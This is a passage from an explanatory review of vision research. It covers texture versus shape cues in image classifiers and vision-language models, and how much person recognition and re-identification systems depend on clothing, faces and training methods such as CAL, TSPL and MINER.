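The researchers disrupted global shape, meaning the overall arrangement of an object, by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. They disrupted local shape, the form of the object's parts, by using a 6 by 6 grid instead. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so each of the smaller pieces was about 37 pixels wide. A dog's head might fit into one piece of the coarse grid, but the finer grid would probably cut through it. They reduced texture with a filter that averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness and colour, which smooths fur or fabric but largely preserves strong edges. They removed colour by turning the pictures grey.

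Twenty people took the same test. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose from a list of category names, without icons, or pressed a button to say it was unclear. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
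| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without much texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. People also lost the most accuracy without local shape, but they kept 76%. A ResNet-50 with the same design and modern training kept 62% without local shape, so the improvement comes from training. Part of it may come from practice, because modern training often covers or swaps patches of a picture, which resembles the shuffling in the test. Some newer networks were less robust, with EfficientNet keeping 24% without local shape and MobileNetV3 keeping 22%.

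The texture and shape figures are hard to compare directly because the treatments differed in strength. By the team's measurements, the filter left about half of the original texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. When the researchers drew only the edges from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto intact pictures, the standard ResNet-50 dropped to 54.0%, compared with 6.9% when they actually shuffled the pieces. The scoring rule also mattered a little. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the highest-scoring answer instead, the 28% rose to 36%.

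The experiment shows that local shape matters a great deal, but not that texture matters little. Its sixteen broad categories also made the test easy. When the team used all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include many breeds of dog, the standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after the texture filter and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than the filter did in 88% of the categories.

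### Everyday, medical and satellite images

The importance of each cue also depends on what the pictures show. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on everyday photographs, medical images and images of the ground from above, using five collections of each type. Local shape was the most important cue in the everyday photographs.

Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections. That makes sense for stained tissue and skin conditions, where colour is part of the diagnosis. One collection was of chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Smoothing, which suppresses texture, reduced accuracy on tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference for images of the retina or skin.

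Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost the most accuracy with the texture filter, and they also lost accuracy without colour. Seen from above, a field or a residential district has a typical pattern but no typical outline.

On the overhead images, starting from ImageNet weights reduced the loss from removing texture or colour by as much as 20% and slightly increased the loss from disrupting shape. Pre-training on objects may likewise affect which cues re-identification networks depend on.

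### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A classifier that uses both texture and shape, but gives texture more weight, can go by texture when the two conflict and still recognise objects by shape when texture is missing. This could explain how a ResNet-50 chooses texture in 78% of conflicts yet keeps 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture is gone. Suppose a classifier gives a category three points if the surface pattern matches and two if the outline matches. A normal leopard gets five points as a leopard. A leopard-print sofa gets three points as a leopard and two as a sofa, so the classifier calls it a leopard. If someone smooths away a real leopard's spots, "leopard" still gets two points and every other category gets none, so the classifier is still right.

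If an answer counts only when it has at least four points, the classifier fails whenever the outline or the pattern is missing. It therefore relies on the outline, even though it follows the pattern whenever the two conflict.

Both kinds of test apply to recognising people. If Anna borrows Ben's shirt, her face and her shirt point to different names, as in the hybrid pictures. If everyone wears the same plain uniform, the shirt gives no information and the system has to use other cues. A system could identify people correctly in uniform and still label Anna as "Ben" when she wears his shirt.

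A network that relies on local shape can still respond mainly to a printed pattern, because local shapes include the rings of a leopard print, the stripes on a sleeve and the letters of a logo, as well as eyes, ears and wheels. Burgert and colleagues define texture partly as repetitive pattern and shape partly as local contour. A leopard's rings are local contours that repeat, so they fit both definitions. A bold print might also partly remain after the filter they use to suppress texture, because that filter preserves strong edges. So the finding that networks use local shape more than texture does not mean that they recognise a leopard by its body.

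Some of the exceptions support this reading. Shuffling harmed recognition unusually little for some categories, including zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls. Each piece of a cut-up zebra image still has stripes, which seem to be enough for the classifier to recognise it.

### What is left of the texture claim

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the original test by using new pictures. They chose ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, and prepared 300 pictures for each. They measured how high a network ranked the right category among all its answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old hybrids.

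The new figure from Kim and colleagues may not apply to a cat, whose outline and coat are both informative, because they selected objects with an unusually clear shape or texture. They also compared 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50 and found that those that made better use of both shape and texture tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. They object that the suppression method used by Burgert and colleagues does not fully account for fine texture either.

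A network trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet can recognise many objects from small local patterns, and such a pattern can outweigh the object's overall outline when the two conflict. This preference for texture is not built into the design of convolutional networks, since Geirhos and colleagues had already shown that different training pictures could reverse it. The networks also use shape, and disrupting local shape harms their performance more than any other change in the suppression test.

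### Vision-language models

Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model, so users can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the earlier shape-texture hybrids to a range of these models and asked them to choose among the 16 categories. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 53% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

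Much of this difference probably comes from the image networks inside the models. CLIP, which many of them use, chose the shape in about 60% of cases on its own. Where Gavrikov and colleagues compared a model with its own image network, the two differed by less than ten percentage points. Training with language may encourage networks to use shape, since CLIP was closest to people in the suppression test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape in image networks trained with language guidance, though it used a small set of pictures.

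The wording of the question also affects which cue a model uses. Gavrikov and colleagues varied the proportion of shape answers from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the objections to the hybrids apply to this result too.

A later test, *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026), showed 26 vision-language models white silhouettes on a black background instead of hybrids. On one set of ImageNet objects, the average accuracy of 16 openly available models fell from 41.4% with full pictures to 6.2% with silhouettes. On a set of 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79.0% to 49.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 53.1%.

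Baranwal and colleagues call this a universal collapse caused by dependence on texture, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Accuracy on a set of thin objects was 47.5% with full pictures and 46.5% with silhouettes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 27% on the Pokémon characters either way. A silhouette also removes colour, background and every contour inside the outline, including the eyes, so the test can't show which of these losses caused a drop. Some silhouettes are hard for people too. The paper's figures for dedicated fans are about 70% on the first generation of Pokémon characters and near zero on later ones.

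*ChromouVQA* (2025) found that vision-language models did well on clean silhouettes but struggled when a coloured or textured pattern camouflaged the shape. The models in that test could use an outline, but had trouble separating it from its surroundings.

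## How much of recognising a person depends on clothing?

People in ordinary photographs often look away from the camera or turn their backs to it. Zhang, Paluri and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Frontal Faces*, included such pictures in their dataset, People In Photo Albums (PIPA). It contains 37,107 photographs from public Flickr albums, in which annotators marked 2,356 people a total of 63,188 times, including from behind. Only 52% of the people pictured had a frontal face sharp enough for face recognition.

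DeepFace found a usable face in 52% of the test pictures and picked the right person out of 581 in 89.3% of those. A network trained on whole-body crops scored 70.6% on the same pictures and 64.3% on the rest. So the face was the better cue when it was visible, but the body network was only about six points less accurate on pictures without a usable face.

A body crop contains clothes, hair, build and some background. Many test pictures came from the same occasions as the training pictures, so people often wore the same outfit in both. Zhang and colleagues warned that clothes are a poor cue when someone appears in several albums, or when everyone dresses alike, as soldiers and sports teams do.

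### Hiding the head and changing the day

*Faceless Person Recognition* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) used PIPA to test how well covering people's heads in photographs protects their identity. The system had about ten named pictures of each person and had to name the same people in other pictures. It combined 17 sets of network outputs, computed from the head, the body and the whole scene. The researchers also trained separate networks on pictures with black boxes over the heads, so that the boxes themselves would not cause errors. The table gives the percentage of pictures the system named correctly.

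| | Same event | Different days |
|---|---|---|
| Head visible | 91.5 | 47.4 |
| Head blurred | 86.7 | 28.8 |
| Head blacked out | 80.9 | 14.7 |
| Always guessing the most common person | 1.04 | 4.65 |

Blacking out the head lowered the system's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points within an event. A change of day lowered it by 44.1 points even though the head was visible. The head mattered much more after a change of day, when blacking it out removed 69% of the system's accuracy, compared with 12% within an event.

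These figures reflect more than clothing, because the system also used body shape and the scene, and photos from a new day usually differ in light, place and company. Blacking out the head also hides the hair and the area around the face, which help with recognition too. In a later test on the same dataset, a network given the whole head scored 83.9% and one given only the face scored 74.5%.

The two columns are not strictly comparable either. The same-event test had 366 people and the different-day test had 65, so guesses are right more often in the second. Having fewer candidates should make the different-day test easier, but the researchers also made it harder by keeping only people with clear evidence of a new date or a visible change in hair, make-up or clothes.

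The same-event test also contains near-duplicates, such as photographs taken one after another. To show how much these help, Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2017), in *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections*, shrank each head to a blurred 40-by-40-pixel square and chose the training picture with the most similar pixel values. This crude method, which involves no learning, named 33.8% of people correctly in the same-event test and 6.8% in the different-day test.

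### Which cues last from one day to the next

The 2017 paper also tested the cues separately. Besides the two splits above, it divided each person's pictures by album, and into older and newer ones. The figures are again percentages of people named correctly.

| | Same event | By album | By date | Different days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Head crop | 76.4 | 67.5 | 57.1 | 36.5 |
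| Body crop | 69.6 | 59.3 | 44.9 | 20.4 |
| Face recogniser | 68.1 | 65.5 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Weighted combination | 90.4 | 86.3 | 80.7 | 70.6 |

The body crop's score fell from 69.6% to 20.4%, while that of the face recogniser, DeepID2+, fell by less than seven points. DeepID2+ could not process about 17% of the pictures, mainly because the face was hidden or turned away, and this lowered its score in every column. The body crop includes the head, so even its 20.4% is not a score for clothes and build alone.

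The older system described each person with 69,632 numbers, while DeepID2+ used only 1,024. When Oh and colleagues simply joined the two lists, the longer one outweighed the face information, much as the larger shirt signal did in the Anna and Ben example. Accuracy on the different-day validation pictures was 51.0%, below the 60.5% that DeepID2+ reached alone. Rescaling both lists and choosing a weight for the face raised accuracy to 70.6%. The best weight was 0.6 for the same-event pictures and 1.5 for the different-day ones.

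A visible face helps most when the clothes have changed. In pictures where software detected no face, the combined system named roughly 80% of people correctly in the same-event test, but only about 20% in the different-day test.

### How one visible face can expose the others

Covering a person's head in one photograph may do little to hide their identity if their face is visible in another from the same occasion. Suppose Anna uploads two pictures from a wedding and blacks out her head in the first. A system can recognise her face in the second and then use her dress to link it to the first, even if every picture labelled with her name was taken on another day.

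Oh and colleagues' 2016 system used a second network to estimate, from heads and bodies, whether two figures in the same album were the same person, and then chose names for the whole album together. This raised different-day accuracy on the validation photographs from 15% to 39% for people who had covered their head in just one picture. It helped little when every head was blacked out, because there was no recognisable face to link to.

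On the final test pictures, with every head blacked out, the full system correctly named 71.3% of people within an event and 23.9% across days. The researchers concluded that making sure no named picture from the same event exists protects a person's privacy better than blacking out their head in every picture of it.

### Why one outfit per person rewards matching clothes

Unlike the systems for photo albums, re-identification systems have to compare strangers across cameras, and many of them train for this with the triplet loss. Each training example consists of an anchor picture *a*, a positive picture *p* of the same person and a negative picture *n* of someone else. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

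max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where m is a chosen margin, such as 0.3. Training moves the anchor closer to the positive and further from the negative, and stops adjusting a triplet once the negative is further away than the positive by at least the margin.

A network whose distances depend almost entirely on clothes can still have zero loss on a triplet. For example, the anchor might be Anna in a green coat, the positive Anna in the same coat on another camera, and the negative Ben in a grey jacket. If the anchor is 0.2 from the positive and 0.9 from the negative, and the margin is 0.3, the loss is max(0, 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.3), which is zero. Zero loss produces no gradient, so this triplet doesn't train the network to use the face.

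A more useful triplet would have Anna in a red jacket as the positive and Ben in a green coat as the negative. The distances would then be roughly 0.9 and 0.2, and the loss would be 1.0. The network could reduce this loss only by using something other than the coat. A dataset in which each person has one outfit cannot contain such a triplet, because the positive always wears what the anchor wears. It can contain two people in similar coats, and those pairs train the network to use other cues, but only enough to tell those people apart.

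*How Important are Faces for Person Re-Identification?* (2020) tested how much faces matter by blurring them in six datasets, and accuracy fell only slightly. But in five of the six datasets nobody changed clothes. The result therefore shows that a network can recognise people with blurred faces while their outfits stay the same, but it is little evidence of how well a search would work a week later, when they may be wearing different clothes.

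A 2026 competition hid people's faces by filming them from above, and they did not change clothes. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) reports that the top three entries for colour pictures ranked the right person first in 99.8% to 100% of searches. The best entry for depth pictures, which record distance instead of colour, reached 98.8%. The best systems could therefore identify people without clothing colour in that setting too, although a bulky coat also changes the outline that a depth camera records.

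### The same people in the same clothes and in others

Two datasets allow a more direct comparison. PRCC has pictures of 221 people, each in two outfits, taken by three cameras, and LTCC has pictures of 152 people, each in two to 14 outfits. In *Two-Stage Prompt Learning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier methods on both datasets and added their own, TSPL. The table gives rank-1 accuracy in per cent.

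| | PRCC, same clothes | PRCC, changed clothes | LTCC, same clothes | LTCC, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ReID | 100 | 61.5 | 84.7 | 36.2 |
| CAL | 100 | 54.3 | 81.5 | 39.8 |
| DCR-ReID | 100 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 42.1 |
| FIRe² | 100 | 65.0 | 79.9 | 44.6 |
| TSPL | 100 | 68.0 | 89.2 | 53.6 |

Every method loses at least 32 points when people change clothes, including the four designed for clothing changes. Nir and colleagues list seven methods, including their own MINER, that score 100% on the PRCC dataset when people wear the same clothes. When people change clothes, those seven score between 55.2% and 74.5%. The best changed-clothes score on the LTCC dataset in their comparison is 60.9%.

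Differences within one paper are safer evidence than differences between papers. Xiao and colleagues and Nir and colleagues both ran CLIP-ReID themselves on PRCC in changed clothes, but the former report a score of 61.5% and the latter 17.5%. Nir and colleagues remark that CLIP-ReID was not designed for clothing changes, but this does not fully explain their low score, because Xiao and colleagues got a much higher one with the same method, also in changed clothes.

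"Changed clothes" can also mean a partial change. Xiao and colleagues show a person in PRCC with a new top but the same trousers. When their system has no information about whether the clothes have changed, a heat map of its response to this person is strongest on the trousers. Some of the successes in the changed-clothes columns may therefore still come from clothing.

When the gallery includes pictures of each person in both the old and the new outfit, rank-1 accuracy can almost completely hide a system's difficulty with changed clothes. The same team tested CAL this way on PRCC, and it reached a rank-1 accuracy of 99.5%, because it only had to rank one picture in the old outfit first. Its mean average precision, which also depends on how high the person's other pictures rank, was 79.9%, compared with 99.8% when all the clothes matched.

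The PRCC results also come from networks trained on other people in the same dataset. Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, tested two leading systems, DIFFER and SapiensID, on footage that neither had trained on. Seven office cameras had recorded 22 people over seven months, with clothing changes between sessions. On the two tests within a session, SapiensID, which uses the face when one is visible, averaged about 63% and DIFFER about 53%, so both fell well short of 100% even without a change of clothes. On the two tests across days, SapiensID averaged about 39% and DIFFER about 37%.

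The researchers then had a general vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, rank the leading candidates from both systems whenever the two disagreed. The averages rose substantially, to about 77% within a session and 52% across days, but the difference between the two settings was still about 25 points, roughly the same as for SapiensID alone.

### Training against an outfit classifier

If a dataset includes several outfits per person, engineers can train a network to rely less on clothes. One well-known method is the clothes-based adversarial loss (CAL), which Gu, Chang and colleagues introduced in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022). CAL requires a label for each outfit as well as each person, so "Anna in the green coat" and "Anna in the red jacket" are separate outfit classes.

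Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the main network stays fixed while a small classifier learns to identify the outfit from the embedding. The classifier's accuracy indicates how much outfit information the embedding contains. In the second, the classifier stays fixed while the main network is trained both to identify the person and to produce embeddings for which the classifier gives high scores to all of that person's outfits, including those not in the picture.

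If s_c is the classifier's score for outfit c and the person has K outfits, the extra loss is the average over those K outfits of

−log [exp(s_c) / (exp(s_c) + Σ_j exp(s_j))]

where j runs over other people's outfits only. Suppose Anna has three outfits and the data contain two outfits of other people, both with a score of 0. If a picture of Anna in her green coat scores 3 for the green coat and 0 for her other two outfits, the loss is 0.76. If the same total is spread evenly, with a score of 1 for each of her outfits, the loss falls to 0.55. The network gains by removing whatever separates Anna's green coat from her red jacket and keeping whatever separates Anna from other people.

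Simply training the network to make the outfit classifier fail would be riskier, because the network might discard information about people's faces as well as their clothes. Each outfit class belongs to one person, so anything that identifies Anna, including her face, also helps to identify her outfits.

In the rerun by Xiao and colleagues, CAL still scored 45.7 points lower on PRCC when people changed clothes than when they wore the same ones, and 41.7 points lower on LTCC. On PRCC, it did worse with changed clothes than CLIP-ReID, which doesn't treat clothing specially. The two methods use different networks with different starting weights, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of CAL's loss.

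CAL looks better on VC-Clothes, a dataset of 512 characters from a computer game. It scored 95.1% when the characters wore the same clothes and 81.4% when they changed clothes, a gap of 13.7 points. PCB, an older method designed for unchanged clothes, had a gap of 32.7 points. But game characters may be easier to tell apart than people on surveillance footage, and the two methods differ in more than their loss functions.

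### Giving people new clothes

Another approach is to use a program to edit the training pictures, which can recolour a person's clothing or replace it with someone else's while keeping the name unchanged. In the Anna and Ben example, this would create pictures of Anna in Ben's shirt, still labelled "Anna", so the shirt would stop predicting the name. The edit has to leave the face and build intact, because otherwise the network would learn from errors in the edited pictures.

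Some methods change the embedding instead of editing pictures. They estimate how an embedding would shift if the person wore something else, and train the network to identify the same person after the shift. One of these methods, CCFA, scored 61.2% on PRCC when people had changed clothes and 99.6% when they hadn't, according to figures that Xiao and colleagues collected. The gap of 38.4 points is smaller than CAL's but still large.

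MINER chooses harder combinations of existing pictures. It groups people who look alike to the network, and for each person it favours pairs of pictures that show very different outfits and come from different cameras. Nir and colleagues tested each choice separately. On PRCC, random selection gave an average rank-1 accuracy of 67.1%. Favouring dissimilar outfits raised this only to 67.5%, while grouping similar-looking people raised it to 72.0%. Doing both gave 73.6%.

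On the PRCC dataset, training the network to tell similar-looking people apart helped more than showing it more extreme changes of outfit. Outfit changes helped more on Celeb-ReID-light, a set of paparazzi pictures in which no person appears twice in the same outfit. Training with dissimilar outfits raised accuracy on that set from 74.3% to 76.0%, while training with similar-looking people raised it to 75.3%.

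The method needs outfit labels and at least two outfits for each person, so it can't help a customer whose only footage comes from a single day.

### Separating clothes from identity with words

TSPL uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to separate the outfit from the person. Xiao and colleagues fill the gap in the phrase "a photo of a … person" with invented words, each a list of adjustable numbers. Some of these words represent the person and are the same for all of that person's pictures. The others represent clothing, and each of the person's outfits has its own set.

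The first stage keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts only the invented words until each phrase matches the right pictures. The person words have to fit Anna in every outfit, so they should describe what stays constant, and the clothing words should describe the rest. The second stage uses the phrases to guide the training of the picture network. A picture of Anna has to match the full phrase for that outfit when the clothes are the same, and the average of her phrases across all her outfits when they have changed. Averaging weakens anything specific to one outfit.

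The operator also tells the finished system whether the clothes have changed or that this is unknown, and it adjusts the embedding accordingly.

In a test, adding these parts to the same basic network raised changed-clothes accuracy from 56.4% to 67.0% on PRCC and from 37.2% to 52.0% on LTCC. Same-clothes accuracy rose slightly, so the gap between the two shrank from 43.5 to 33.0 points on PRCC and from 47.2 to 36.2 points on LTCC, or by about a quarter on each.

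Removing the clothing words gave 64.9% on PRCC and 48.0% on LTCC, and averaging the phrases worked better. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that clothes hold useful information even when they change. For example, a person may always wear similar clothes. This can help in a search, but it also means the best version of the system still uses clothes.

DIFFER also uses written descriptions, which cover clothing and pose as well as lasting features of the body. It suppresses information about clothing and pose by gradient reversal. Part of the network learns to predict them, but the correction passed back to the earlier layers has its sign flipped, so those layers lose that information.

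### What the special methods add and what they cost

Much of the improvement in recognising people who have changed clothes may come from ordinary training. Nir and colleagues report rank-1 accuracies on this task for EVA-CLIP, a large general-purpose image network, with different amounts of further training.

| | PRCC | LTCC | Celeb-ReID-light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.3 | 15.0 | 57.7 |
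| Ordinary training on names | 65.1 | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| DIFFER | 68.5 | 58.2 | 75.6 |
| MINER | 74.5 | 60.2 | 77.2 |

Ordinary training, with a loss that has no term for clothes, added 25.8 points on PRCC and 39.6 on LTCC. Part of the gain probably comes from training pictures that show each person in several outfits. Part must also come from learning to compare people, which EVA-CLIP had not been trained to do.

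The methods designed to suppress clothing cues added less. If accuracy on PRCC with unchanged clothes is taken as 100%, ordinary training of EVA-CLIP fell 34.9 points short when clothes changed. DIFFER recovered 3.4 of those points, about a tenth, and MINER recovered 9.4, a little over a quarter. Ordinary training of EVA-CLIP also scored about ten points higher than the 55.2% published for CAL, which used a smaller, older network. The choice of starting network seems to matter here at least as much as the method for suppressing clothing cues, which fits the large differences Metz and colleagues found between pre-trained models.

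Suppressing clothes could also make a system worse at recognising people who haven't changed clothes. PRCC can't be used to measure this effect because nearly every method scores 100% there when clothes are unchanged. Xiao and colleagues measured it on LTCC by giving TSPL the wrong instruction. When they told it that clothes had changed although they had not, rank-1 accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.1%, and mean average precision fell from 74.2% to 69.1%. When they told it that clothes had not changed although they had, rank-1 accuracy fell from 52.0% to 48.5% on LTCC and from 67.0% to 61.4% on PRCC.

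In this system, rank-1 accuracy fell less from ignoring useful clothes than from relying on misleading ones. The result may not apply to methods that suppress clothing permanently. On LTCC, for instance, FIRe² scored 8.4 points higher than CLIP-ReID when people had changed clothes and 4.8 points lower when they wore the same clothes.

MINER scored 93.8% on LTCC, compared with 85.0% for DIFFER, and Nir and colleagues cite this as evidence that MINER does not sacrifice accuracy when clothes stay the same. But the test used LTCC's mixed gallery, which includes pictures of people in both the old outfit and a new one, so part of the improvement could come from pictures in changed clothes.

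### Uniforms and modest dress

A uniform reveals little about who is wearing it, but may still narrow the search. On a football pitch, the colour of a shirt rules out the other team but leaves eleven players, and a number on the back may identify one of them. Researchers have built re-identification datasets from football and basketball matches partly because teammates look so similar. A network that has learned to ignore clothing would probably ignore the shirt number too.

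Modest dress can make clothes less distinctive and also hide other cues. A headscarf covers the hair, and a long, loose garment hides much of the body's outline. Methods that suppress clothing cues work only if other useful cues remain visible, so they may help least with people who dress this way.

*A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 117,455 pictures of 1,847 people, mostly from surveillance cameras in Iran. The locations included a university campus, a mosque and two shops. The team also filmed the Arbaeen procession in Iraq, where most people wear black in mourning. Earlier datasets mainly show Western and East Asian clothing.

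Two established systems, CLIP-ReID and SOLIDER, scored lower on these pictures than on two common benchmarks. CLIP-ReID's mean average precision was 38.09 points lower than on Market-1501, a dataset filmed at a campus supermarket in Beijing, and 21.74 points lower than on MSMT17, a harder dataset with more cameras. For SOLIDER, the differences were 50.75 and 23.01 points.

Clothing can't account for the whole difference, because the team also deliberately included unusual camera angles, sudden changes in brightness, cameras of varying quality and people partly hidden by others. The smaller differences from MSMT17 are probably a better guide to the effect of clothing, since that dataset also has difficult lighting and many cameras, but even they include the effect of a new location.

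Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues report that training on the new pictures raised rank-1 accuracy by about 40%. This suggests that the people could be told apart, but that networks trained mostly on other styles of dress had not learned the cues that distinguish them. If such a network relies on clothes, its false matches will tend to be people dressed like the person sought, which in a crowd of women in black could be almost any of them.

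## Do trained networks come to represent faces all the same?

A network that identifies Anna by her coat may also have learned something about her face, unless claim (b) is right and networks never acquire a concept of a face. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a network has a concept, but they can measure at least three things the word could mean. Selective response means that some of the network's units (the numbers each layer computes from the layer before) are higher for faces than for other pictures. Use means that the network's answers change when someone covers or alters the face. Transfer means that what the network learned about faces also works on new people and new kinds of picture.

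A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might have a unit that responds to faces but doesn't affect any of its answers, or it might identify people in its training set by their faces but be unable to tell strangers apart.

### Body networks tested on faces

*Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (Metz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) tested use and transfer in four networks trained to identify people from whole-body pictures. All four started from ImageNet weights and then trained on nearly 2 million pictures of 4,788 people from nine datasets. About 59% of the pictures came from datasets in which people change clothes. Training used the triplet loss, which compares an anchor picture with another picture of the same person and with a negative, a picture of someone else. For each anchor, the team chose the negative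 that the network currently placed closest to it, so the network had to keep separating people whose pictures it placed close together. The labels identified people, and nothing in the training singled out the face.

Two of the networks, BIDDS and Swin-BIDDS, are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how to combine information from them. The other two, LCRIM and NLCRIM, are convolutional. LCRIM first learned to predict descriptions such as "broad shoulders" and "long legs", and NLCRIM is its counterpart without that step.

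To test whether the networks use the face, the team ran face-detection software on two datasets with clothing changes, PRCC and HumanID, and covered each detected face with a black box. Accuracy fell for every network on most measures. BIDDS was the least affected on PRCC, losing only mean average precision. The losses were larger on HumanID, the harder dataset, and larger for the two convolutional networks, which were less accurate to begin with. Rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches that ranked the right person first, fell more than the share that ranked them in the top 20, so the face seems to help most in choosing among the top few candidates.

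The boxes themselves may have caused some of this loss. Oh and colleagues had trained networks on pictures with boxes over the heads to avoid that problem, but Metz and colleagues describe no such training. On the other hand, the test could have missed some of the face's contribution, because the boxes left most of the hair visible and the team left a picture unchanged if the software found no face in it.

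The team then tested the body networks on cropped images of faces alone and compared them with a network trained on faces. One measure was AUC, the chance that a random pair of pictures of the same person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of pictures of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. All four body networks recognised faces to some degree, and on the PRCC faces BIDDS had a higher AUC than the face network. Rank-1 accuracy was low for every network, including the face network, because the face images were of poor quality.

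Metz and colleagues also tested the networks on better pictures, using 9,164 photographs of 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Both transformers had a higher AUC than the face network on these photographs, but all four body networks were much worse than the face network at retrieval, which means finding the right person in a gallery.

A network can have a high AUC and retrieve poorly, because in a search the right picture has to outrank every wrong one. The gallery contained 4,582 pictures, half of the photographs. With an AUC of 0.98, a picture of the right person would rank, on average, below roughly 2% of the wrong pictures, or about 90 of them. A face network with a slightly lower AUC could retrieve better if its mistakes were concentrated in a few very difficult pairs.

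The comparison may also have favoured the body networks. The paper describes resizing the pictures for the face network but does not mention aligning them, and alignment had made a large difference to DeepFace. It also does not mention cropping the Labeled Faces in the Wild photographs, which usually include some hair, collar and background. Even so, these networks, trained only to identify whole people, could get a good deal of information about identity from faces.

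### What else the embeddings contain

The same team used linear probes, simple models trained on the embeddings, to find out what other information the embeddings contained. A probe trained on half the people could predict the gender of the other half. Other probes could predict whether someone was walking towards the camera or across its view, and which of three datasets a picture came from. A picture's source has nothing to do with who is in it, so the embeddings must retain some trace of the camera, the place or the picture quality.

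The networks that were better at identifying people also tended to keep more information about gender and viewpoint. Networks evidently don't need to discard information unrelated to identity to recognise people well.

Pal, Huang and Chellappa (2025), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender*, object that a linear probe detects only information that a simple model can extract. They estimated mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing an embedding reduces uncertainty about an attribute, whatever form the relation takes. For an embedding X and an attribute Z, it is

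I(X; Z) = D_KL(P_XZ ‖ P_X ⊗ P_Z)

Here D_KL measures how much the actual joint distribution of embeddings and attributes differs from what it would be if the two were unrelated. A second neural network estimates this difference.

Pal and colleagues examined three re-identification networks with 704,999 frames showing 2,077 people. In the last attention layer, body-mass index had the highest mutual-information score, followed by vertical camera angle, gender and horizontal viewing angle. The researchers conclude that body-mass index plays a dominant role in recognition, but mutual information can't establish this. Like a probe, it measures what an embedding contains, and some of that information may not affect which pictures the system matches.

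Metz and colleagues came closer to testing which parts of an embedding are useful by deleting some of them. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which embeddings differ most, then removed the leading ones. On the DeepChange dataset, this raised the rank-1 accuracy of some networks by nearly 90% of its original value. The largest gain on HumanID was 10%. The biggest differences between embeddings were therefore poor guides to identity, though the experiment did not establish whether they came from clothes, cameras or something else.

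### Face-selective units, with and without training

Units that respond to faces can appear without training, so finding one in a trained network does not by itself show that training produced it. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, with brightness, contrast, size and position controlled. An average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces.

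Some of these units are probably false positives. The team used a threshold of one in a thousand without correcting for the number of units, so about 43 could pass by chance. But the units responded more to new sets of faces than to other objects, and this difference disappeared when the researchers scrambled the faces. A simple classifier that used only the face-selective units could separate faces from other pictures almost as well as one that used the whole layer.

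Baek and colleagues also found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including a flower, the gazania, so random weights had not given the network any special knowledge of faces. Selective units were more common for categories whose pictures produced similar responses across the random network, as pictures with a simple, consistent layout tend to do. A classifier could detect faces from units that preferred the other objects, since those units also responded differently to a face than to a chair.

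Ordinary training on ImageNet, which has pictures with faces in them but no category for faces, then made the face-selective units less selective. Selectivity also fell after training on a version of ImageNet with no recognisable faces. It rose when the team added face pictures to the training set, although the number of face-selective units still fell.

Networks can develop more specialised processing when faces have their own labels. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022, *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*) found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed partly distinct systems for the two, although the designers had not built in this division. In such a network, switching off the units that matter most for faces harms face recognition much more than object recognition. The team also found this kind of division, to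 varying degrees, with other visual categories.

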